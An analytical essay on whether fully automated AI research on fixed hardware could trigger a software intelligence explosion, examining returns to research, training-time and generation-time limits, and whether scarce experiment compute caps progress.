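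The median run of the Davidson-Houlden model starts with an eightfold speed-up. If labour added after the first day contributed nothing while problems kept getting harder, rough arithmetic with the model's equations suggests that software would double about 11 times in the first year instead of 35, giving 1.4 years of AI progress instead of 4.4. This assumption is harsher than anything Trammell proposes, since it rules out gains from smarter researchers as well as from extra ones. But the result shows that even a run with very little acceleration needs a growing workforce to keep up its pace.

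Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The period needs to be fixed because progress can slow either when agents' work overlaps or when the easy problems run out, and researchers have to distinguish the two causes. He says hardly anyone has studied the question.

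### Training the next model

Many software gains reach AI researchers only through a newly trained model, so if research gets faster and training runs do not, training time will eventually limit the pace of progress. In the retraining variant of the Davidson-Houlden simulation, the company avoids this by using part of its software gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models.

Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that in a typical explosion, software doubles about five times before its pace of improvement doubles. In the variant it has to double six times, because one doubling goes into halving the training time. When progress is slowing down, the company can let training runs get longer and use the gain to build better models, so progress slows more gently.

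In the simulation's code, this changes a single line. Each doubling of software used to take 2^x times as long as the one before, where x = p(1/r − 1). The variant replaces x with x/(1 + |x|), which has the same sign but is closer to zero. At the start of the median run, x goes from −0.05 to −0.048, and each doubling is 3.2% shorter than the last instead of 3.4%. The probabilities hardly move:

| Progress from software | Period | Without retraining | With retraining |
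|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | One year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years | One year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years | Four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | Four months | 12% | 14% |

Although retraining is a source of delay, it leaves every probability the same or slightly higher. The gentler slowdown may partly explain this, since every simulated explosion eventually slows as software nears its limits. Differences of a point or two could also come from the random draws.

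The assumption that one doubling of software halves the training time may be too optimistic. On fixed chips, halving it requires doubling training efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden elsewhere count as two doublings of software. Assuming two would make little difference to the median run, where the pace of progress would take 22 software doublings to double at its initial rate of acceleration, instead of 21.

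A more serious problem is that the variant only accounts for changes in training time after the first day. Davidson and Houlden say that their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training, but the growth-model calculation behind the figure of 15 has no term for it. On the first day of the median simulation, software progress becomes eight times faster, so a three-month training run would have to shrink to 11 days to keep pace. Under the variant's assumptions, shortening the run that much would take three doublings of software, or about a month of progress at the new pace, which is manageable. But the simulation sets no minimum length for a training run, and a laboratory may not be able to train a leading model in 11 days.

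### How long each turn of the loop takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that such a minimum would change the mathematics of an explosion. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and it varies greatly with what AI is improving. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, a better way of pretraining models takes months, and a better scaffold for an existing model can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the rest improves too.

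Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn of the loop achieves:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings per turn

Economics-style models don't distinguish between a loop that doubles performance every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds, because they include only the doubling time, which is the same for both. They treat improvement as continuous, so every gain, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

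In the accelerating case of Forethought's toy example, the eleventh doubling takes about three and a half days and the twenty-first takes less than five hours. Doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

Now suppose that no turn of the loop can take less than a week. A laboratory can then complete at most 52 turns in a year. Each turn improves the software by a finite amount, so its level cannot become infinite by any date. Growth could still be extremely fast. If each turn squared the level of software, a level of 10 would become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

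Software can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit and software never becomes infinite. The only other requirement is that the improvements add up without limit, which even steadily shrinking improvements can do.

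Performance reaches infinity in finite time only if both the loop's turns take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. In Ord's comparison, a loop whose nth turn takes 1/n units of time never gets there, even if every turn multiplies performance by an astronomically growing factor. Shortening the nth turn slightly, to 1/n^1.01, lets the loop reach infinity in finite time, even if that turn adds only 1/n to performance.

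A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions through faster chips. If AI researchers double the speed of their own chips in two years, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. With hardware frozen, generation times would have to shrink through software alone. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero by any means.

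Ord argues that when each turn of the loop takes time, growth can keep speeding up without reaching infinity at a definite date, and he considers this the normal case. In the standard equations, by contrast, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on indefinitely, it would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. Many readers of the economics-style papers would conclude from the first three months that it was on course for infinity.

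Measuring returns to research over a limited period therefore cannot show whether growth will blow up. An r above 1 is evidence that it will, but the outcome also depends on how far generation times can fall. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over more of the work, settle into a fast but steady exponential once generation times stopped falling, and later level off. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

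Generation time affects Davidson and Houlden's finite forecasts, even though their ceiling already rules out infinite software. Suppose that in the median run software gains reach the AI workforce only when a new model arrives, while problems keep getting harder. By rough arithmetic, the first year's progress then falls from 4.4 years to about 3.9 with a new model every month, and to just under three with one every three months. This overstates the delay, because gains in running efficiency and scaffolding can reach existing models at once, and the initial speed-up may already account for some of it. Even so, the assumed generation time makes more difference here than the retraining variant suggests.

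The fastest simulated explosions are the most vulnerable to delays from training time. Ten years of progress in four months requires 80 doublings of software, or one every day and a half. If training a new model took two weeks, each model would have to be more than a year's progress ahead of the last, with no intermediate models to help build it. The 12% of simulations that go this fast therefore need either very short training runs or large gains that require no retraining.

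Ord does not think his argument makes automated research safe. A tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

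## Returns to research on hardware of fixed size

In the median run of the Davidson-Houlden simulation, progress accelerates only because r starts at 1.2, just above the threshold. Because no laboratory exists where AI does all the research, researchers estimate r from years in which people did the research and compute kept growing, then adjust the estimate for automated research on fixed chips.

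### Dividing progress by effort

The basic estimate is a ratio of two growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

Strictly, r relates software progress to all the research done so far, not just this year's. But if yearly research input grows at a constant rate, the running total eventually grows at the same rate, so modellers can use the growth rate of yearly input instead.

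Forethought gives a rough example that covers algorithms of every kind, not just AI. Between 1970 and 2014, employment in American programming jobs rose about 12-fold and computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold, which Forethought puts at around 7% growth a year. The median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. However, nearly half of the classes hardly improved, so the median is just above a large group whose r would be near zero by the same calculation. Forethought asks readers to be especially sceptical of this figure.

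Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have made more careful estimates for individual fields. Their paper *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reviews ways of measuring returns to research and applies them to five kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
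| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

(The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, where the range is a 95% interval calculated from the standard error.)

Only the satisfiability solvers have a range entirely above 1, and Forethought considers them less relevant to leading AI systems than computer vision. Chess has the best data and the only central estimate below 1. Even for chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho say there is only weak evidence that research effort drives progress. The relationship is statistically significant, but they could not correct for reverse causation, such as progress attracting more developers. They also find that simply dividing growth rates probably overstates the returns in chess by a lot.

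Ho and Parker Whitfill published newer estimates of r in 2025, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists as 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. The range for language models starts just above 1, at 1.1, and extends to 3.2. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that such a count can miss researchers in neighbouring fields whose work also helps, or include people whose work doesn't. If the number of missed researchers grows faster or slower than the number counted, the estimate of r will be wrong.

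The estimate of r can depend more on which staff are counted than on any other part of the calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would give an r of about 4.4. Laboratories use outside research as well as their own, so the relevant growth rate is probably between the two.

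An estimate of r is also a poor guide to how fast progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4. They calculate that if r stayed there after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, even with no initial jump from today's pace. However, the same averages give a λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would speed up research 2.6 times, as if researchers working in parallel helped one another instead of duplicating work. At the Davidson-Houlden median for λ, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 23%. With that λ and the same r, a tenfold acceleration would take about 40 doublings of software instead of 8.5, and about six years instead of one and a half.

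### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4, which they consider the best data available on AI research, and adjust it in five steps.

| Step | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 | Measured, with a wide range |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Judgement, informed by experiments and productivity studies |
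| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Ratio of two measurements |
| Fewer easy improvements left by the time of full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Calculated from a measured trend and a guessed ceiling |

The largest increase is for capability, because more efficient training also makes each copy a better researcher. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency has the same effect as about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments and choose 2.

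They raise r again, by a factor of 1.45, to account for techniques that improve a model after its main training run, which the computer-vision data leave out. Forethought reports that one such technique often improves a language model in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. But these techniques may soon yield little further improvement if the underlying model stays the same. No measurement supports the specific factor of 1.45.

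The next two steps adjust for the hardware freeze. As compute grew in the past, researchers could run more experiments of any fixed size each year, but not more at the scale of the newest models. Techniques like prompting also need much less compute to test. Davidson and Houlden therefore cut r by only a quarter.

Growing hardware also let researchers search for algorithms that work only at larger scales, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. They lose this opportunity when hardware is fixed. To estimate how much this matters, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Epoch AI finds that training efficiency doubles every 9 months, while OpenAI, which tracked the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance, finds a doubling every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware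 and multiply r by 9/16.

This is the only part of the freeze adjustment that uses measurements, and the two measurements may not really differ. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months around Epoch AI's 9 months, and that interval includes OpenAI's 16. The right correction could be close to nothing, or much larger than 9/16.

The last step lowers r to account for research done before full automation. Returns to research are lower in most fields than in software, and Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like other fields. If r falls linearly from 1.7 to zero at a ceiling about ten orders of magnitude away, it drops by 0.17 for every order of magnitude of progress. They allow for three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5, to about 1.2. If full automation came after half as much progress, r would be about 1.45.

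Most of the steps are multiplications, so changing one changes the final estimate. That estimate is about 0.6 without the increase for capability, about 0.8 without the increase for fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, and about 2.1 without the factor of 9/16. Starting from Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models gives about 1.6. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers all these results and represents the evidence better than the median does.

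Davidson and Houlden's growth equation suggests cutting r by more than the quarter they allow for experiments. In that equation, growth in research input is a weighted average of growth in labour and growth in compute, with equal weights at the median. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites recent growth rates of about 2.3-fold a year for OpenAI's staff and 3.7-fold a year for spending on compute. At those rates, labour accounts for only about 40% of the growth in research input. When compute stops growing, r should therefore fall to about 40% of the simple ratio, rather than 75%.

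Putting 40% into the chain gives a final r of about 0.6. Rough arithmetic with the simulation's equations suggests that the median run would then make about 1.5 years of progress in its first year, down from 4.4. AI would still advance faster than it does now, but each doubling of software would take longer than the one before. Davidson and Houlden can reply that the number of experiments at the scale of the newest models is what matters. That number has hardly grown, so past progress did not depend on its growth and the data need little correction.

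### More copies or better copies

The increase for capability depends on what a company gets from better software. In their supplement, Chan and colleagues consider two simple cases. If every improvement reduces the compute needed to run models, doubling the quality of software doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips. If every improvement makes training more efficient, the company gets better researchers rather than more, and they assume that doubling the quality of software still doubles effective research labour. In both cases, r therefore has its usual threshold of 1.

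Relaxing that assumption shows how much depends on it. Suppose each doubling of training efficiency is worth g doublings of the workforce. Progress then accelerates if g × r is above 1, where r counts doublings of training efficiency. Here is what different values of g do to the computer-vision estimate, before any allowance for the freeze:

| What the gain in training efficiency is worth | g | g × r |
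|---|---|---|
| More copies only, low estimate | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| More copies only, high estimate, or Chan and colleagues' assumption | 1 | 1.4 |
| Better copies, from small machine-learning experiments | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Better copies, Davidson and Houlden's choice | 2 | 2.8 |
| Better copies, from studies of human productivity | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The two "copies only" values come from Davidson and Houlden's reading of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. On their reading, a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of given ability by a factor of two to four.

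Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, as Chan and colleagues note, but running efficiency translates most directly into the size of an AI workforce. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns in both.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from gains in running efficiency alone. They lower it from 1.4 to about 1 to convert from training to running efficiency, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as pruning (removing parts of a trained model), storing a model's numbers at lower precision, and sending easy questions to smaller models. They conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability.

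That estimate includes no deduction for frozen hardware or for improvements found before full automation. With the same deductions as in the main chain, it falls to between 0.3 and 0.6. The deductions may be too severe here, since researchers can test many of these methods without large experiments. Even so, a company that could only run more copies of the same AI researcher would probably see progress slow. The argument for acceleration on fixed chips depends on AI researchers becoming better as well as more numerous.

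Chan and colleagues suggest that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius. If so, the true g could be higher than any of these values.

### Two conditions instead of one

*Efficiency vs Capability* starts from the same concern. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible and replaces the single measure of software with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, and it also rises when AI does them better.

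In this model, extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. With fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

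Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The lower it is, the more the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, and the faster their share has to shrink. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, human labour becomes the bottleneck. Rapid capability gains without rapid efficiency gains spread the same compute over more and more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each.

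The efficiency returns are 1.07, as given earlier, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. To estimate the capability returns, the paper uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and the paper attributes 46% of the growth to software. It estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

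The 60% is uncertain because it depends on how much research work consists of very long tasks, and the paper estimates this from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour reduces the 60% to about 30% and the capability returns to about 1.4.

Both returns are above 1 in 49% of the paper's simulations, and efficiency has the lower return in 80%. The paper warns against reading 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

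Both conditions matter if hardware is frozen at a set early date, but only the efficiency condition should matter if it is frozen at automation, when no human-only tasks are left. The value of 1.07 is almost exactly at that condition's threshold. However, the paper does not claim to describe full automation, and two of its simplifications could bias its results in opposite directions. Its efficiency figures mainly track the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so they largely miss the gains from AI that chooses research directions better than any person could. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of that compute could slow research even if both conditions held.

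### Improvements that depend on scale

How far r falls on fixed hardware depends on how much past software progress came from improvements that, like the transformer, help mainly in large training runs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retrained older AI architectures with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the compute used for leading models. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all the others together contributed about 2.6.

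A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is one doubling every eight years. Given the recent growth in laboratory staff, that rate implies an r of only about 0.1. If that value applied during a hardware freeze, automated research would produce a short burst of software progress, after which progress would become very slow.

But 0.1 is too low for a freeze, because a laboratory keeps its present computers rather than going back to those of 2012. It also keeps the full benefit of its existing methods and can look for new ones that work at its current scale. It loses only the additional benefit that larger computers would have brought.

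Suppose a new architecture needs half as much computation as its rival in a small training run, and a tenth as much in a run a thousand times larger. As laboratories move from the small run to the large one, the measured advantage of the new architecture grows fivefold without any new discovery. A hardware freeze would stop gains of this kind, but researchers could still find new architectures. The factor of 2,700 includes both kinds of gain, so r on fixed hardware probably lies between 0.1 and the unadjusted estimate.

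*Efficiency vs Capability* uses the 2.6-fold figure as one of four estimates of efficiency progress, with a weight of one-sixth. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower them to about 0.1. Averaging makes sense if all four estimates measure the same thing with some error, but the 2.6-fold figure is the only one that excludes, by design, gains that depend on scale. For a hardware freeze, it is more useful as a lower bound than as part of the average.

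Half the weight in that average goes to the falling cost of running AI. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. This rate relates more directly to the size of an AI workforce than any measure of training efficiency does, but the estimate comes from a small set of publicly available models between April 2024 and November 2025.

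Total prices for a given level of ability have fallen much faster, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from using more compute for training. A laboratory can make a model roughly ten times cheaper to run by training it with ten to a hundred times as much compute. On frozen hardware a laboratory could still do this, but it would have to take the compute from its experiments or its AI researchers. Estimating r for a freeze from the recent fall in prices would therefore give too high a number.

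DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models of the time with far less training compute. This is good evidence that researchers with limited hardware can still find large software improvements, which makes an r as low as 0.1 hard to believe.

DeepSeek's efficient model is much weaker evidence that r would stay above 1. The company had fewer chips than its rivals, but it built on the transformer and other methods that laboratories elsewhere had developed while compute was growing. Its training run also used roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-3's had in 2020. A single efficient model also can't show whether the next doubling of efficiency would be harder to find, and r depends on that.

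### Better data

Software progress also comes from better training data, and laboratories have already made some of the easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives the example of removing duplicated text from web data. Laboratories have also corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Neither improvement needed AI to do the research, and a laboratory can make each only once.

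New data will probably take more compute to produce. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress. In mathematics and coding, developers increasingly have a model attempt problems and then train it on whether the attempts succeed. This method suits AI research because AI agents can make a change and quickly test whether it helped. It suits fields like biology less because feedback may require slow, expensive real-world work.

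On fixed chips, generating practice data with a model takes compute away from training, experiments and running AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that each doubling of effective compute may improve capabilities less than they assume, because in the past developers did not have to spend much compute producing good data. Better data would raise r if AI researchers could keep improving it mainly by thinking harder about what to collect and how to present it. If each improvement instead needed more generated attempts than the last, r on frozen hardware would be lower than the historical record suggests.

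## Whether scarce experiment compute stops the acceleration

In the Davidson-Houlden model, AI researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking more. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion doubt that this could go on for long, because machine learning researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. In their view, once a laboratory has designed its experiments as well as it can, adding AI researchers gets nothing more out of the same chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

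### A formula with a speed limit

Forethought puts this argument into mathematical form with a constant-elasticity production function, which economists use to describe how two inputs combine:

R = (α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R, L and C still stand for research input, cognitive labour and experiment compute, but each is now expressed as a multiple of its level before automation. α is the weight of labour, and ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is below 1 when ρ is negative.

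If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, research input therefore cannot exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ), no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory has or how clever they are. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the old level.

| ρ | σ | Research input with 900 times the labour | With a million times the labour | With unlimited labour |
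|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top row is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which enough labour can produce any amount of research. Davidson and Houlden assume this, as does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiment compute but acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck. The AI Futures Model is an exception, with a cap of about 15-fold.

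Forethought treats these multiples as speeds of software progress. Under the Davidson-Houlden growth equation, the parallel-work penalty would also apply to them. At the median λ of 0.6, a 32-fold limit on research input becomes an eightfold limit on speed, which is no higher than the median run's speed on its first day.

The limit is very sensitive to α, which Forethought calls less important than ρ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes about two-thirds of leading laboratories' research spending. In a competitive market, that share would also be compute's weight in the formula. With a weight of one-third for labour, a ρ of −0.2 limits research to 7.6 times its old level instead of 32 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of spending on research of all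 kinds, which raises the limit to about 410 times.

The weights on labour and compute matter even where research output has no cap. In the Cobb-Douglas case with fixed compute, only labour can grow, so Ho and Whitfill multiply their estimates of r by labour's share of research input, one-third. This lowers r from 1.3 to about 0.4 for computer vision and from 1.9 to about 0.6 for language models. Unlimited labour could still produce unlimited research, but software would not improve fast enough to supply that labour, so progress would slow.

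### What a mild shortage does to the median run

Forethought concludes that any ρ between −0.2 and 0 gives similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, and therefore that compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. The table gives some reason to doubt this. At 900 times the labour, a ρ of −0.2 already yields only a third as much research as Cobb-Douglas, and the feedback loop is weakened more than that comparison suggests.

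Whether progress accelerates depends on how much the next doubling of labour helps. In the formula, a 1% increase in labour raises research input by s%, where

s = α · L^ρ / (α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ)

Before automation, s equals α, which is 0.5 with equal weights, and in the Cobb-Douglas case it stays at 0.5. If ρ is −0.2, the 900-fold jump in labour on the first day cuts s to 0.2, because the laboratory has plenty of labour but few experiments. The returns to research then fall from λα/β, or 1.2 at the median, to λs/β, or 0.49, so each doubling of software takes longer than the last from the first day on. The median run accelerates only if ρ is above about −0.05 or, equivalently, σ is above about 0.95.

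Rough arithmetic with the other median inputs unchanged gives the following progress in the first year after automation:

| ρ | r on the first day | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, AI progress is slower than before automation, when laboratories were still adding chips. The effect is this large partly because the median run starts close to the threshold. A run with an r of 3 under Cobb-Douglas would still accelerate at first if ρ were −0.2. The calculation also assumes that better software never reduces the compute an experiment needs, an assumption Forethought disputes.

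### Evidence from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether σ is above or below 1. If it is below 1, software can explode on fixed compute only if β is below zero, meaning that improvements get easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

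The method relies on laboratories choosing between hiring people and renting chips. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a laboratory can replace people with compute, the more its compute per employee should rise in response. If a tenfold fall in compute's relative price raises compute per employee 100-fold, σ is 2. If the increase is only about threefold, σ is 0.5.

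Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 when they measure research compute in ordinary operations. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes, and scarce compute would not stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then use a second measure of experiments, because a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the newest models as they grow. They divide research compute by training compute, which gives the number of experiments the laboratory could run at the scale of its main models. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

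The answer reverses because the price of the research input falls in one version and rises in the other. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant input is raw computation, they were moving heavily towards it as its price fell, as they would if it could replace people. If the relevant input is a frontier-scale experiment, its price was rising, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. In that case laboratories spent more on experiments despite the rising price, as they would if they could not do without them.

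Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different subsets and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

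They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the σ estimate of 0.89 is below 1. It corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, low enough to keep the median Davidson-Houlden run from accelerating. So even if raw compute is the right measure, the evidence that σ exceeds 1 depends on how one prices chips.

After allowing for errors in the data, the 95% range for σ starts at about 1.3 in the raw-compute version and ends at about 0.7 in the version based on frontier-scale experiments. Even a σ of 0.7, with equal weights, limits research to five or six times its former level. The choice of version therefore matters more than the statistical noise within either, although ranges based on four laboratories are probably too narrow.

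The data can't settle that choice, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so only the number of employees varies, and that figure includes people who do no research. They warn that, for this reason, the frontier-scale estimate "could be badly wrong".

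Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the right measure, σ should not have changed. The change is therefore evidence against the raw-compute estimate, but it gives little support for the exact value of the near-zero estimate.

A larger dataset of the same kind would also be limited, because compute grew much faster than staff between 2014 and 2024. Automation on frozen hardware would instead multiply labour while compute stayed fixed. The formula assumes that σ is the same whichever input grows faster, but this is untested because no laboratory has yet had a large surplus of research talent relative to chips.

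### The sceptical case

Erdil and Barnett made the best-known argument for a hard bottleneck before any estimate for AI laboratories existed. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they think it more plausible that research needs both thinking and experimental data, with neither able to fully replace the other.

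Erdil and Barnett offer three pieces of evidence that scarce experiment compute would limit the acceleration. First, among the kinds of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the compute contributed to the progress. Second, researchers have already automated much of their work with programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, without any dramatic acceleration in science. Third, Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett say that with such a value, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

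Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, could not tell how the estimate of "less than an order of magnitude" was derived. One possible derivation uses the growth equations from the Davidson-Houlden model. If AI takes over research with no initial jump in labour, s starts at 0.5. In that case, with a σ of 0.7 and the median λ and β, r falls below 1 once labour has slightly more than doubled.

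Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that none of the three pieces of evidence is strong. Compute and software could have grown together because investment drove both. Partial automation would have had modest effects in any case, since people still did the remaining work. And evidence from factories may not apply to laboratories. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an explosion is unlikely by default, but do not rule it out.

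Practical experience gives the sceptics better support. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that some software ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. It adds that some successful techniques, such as training models to reason, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so a laboratory that relied on small experiments would have rejected them. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, also points to a shortage of training compute as a separate constraint from experiment compute, since part of past software progress came from using existing methods in larger training runs.

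### Replies about how easily labour replaces compute

In several of his replies, Davidson accepts the formula and argues that σ is higher in AI research than in the economic studies. He was told that those studies' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15.

One reason is that those studies measure what happens when a business gets more workers. An explosion would also bring smarter and faster workers, who could choose experiments better, design them to answer several questions at once, and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could not quite produce that speedup. The survey is tiny and records guesses, but it covers the kind of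 improvement that manufacturing data leave out.

Studies usually find lower values of σ over short periods than over long ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. If a factory suddenly doubles its staff, people will get in each other's way until somebody reorganises the production line. Davidson argues that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. But reorganising may require testing new research methods on the same scarce chips.

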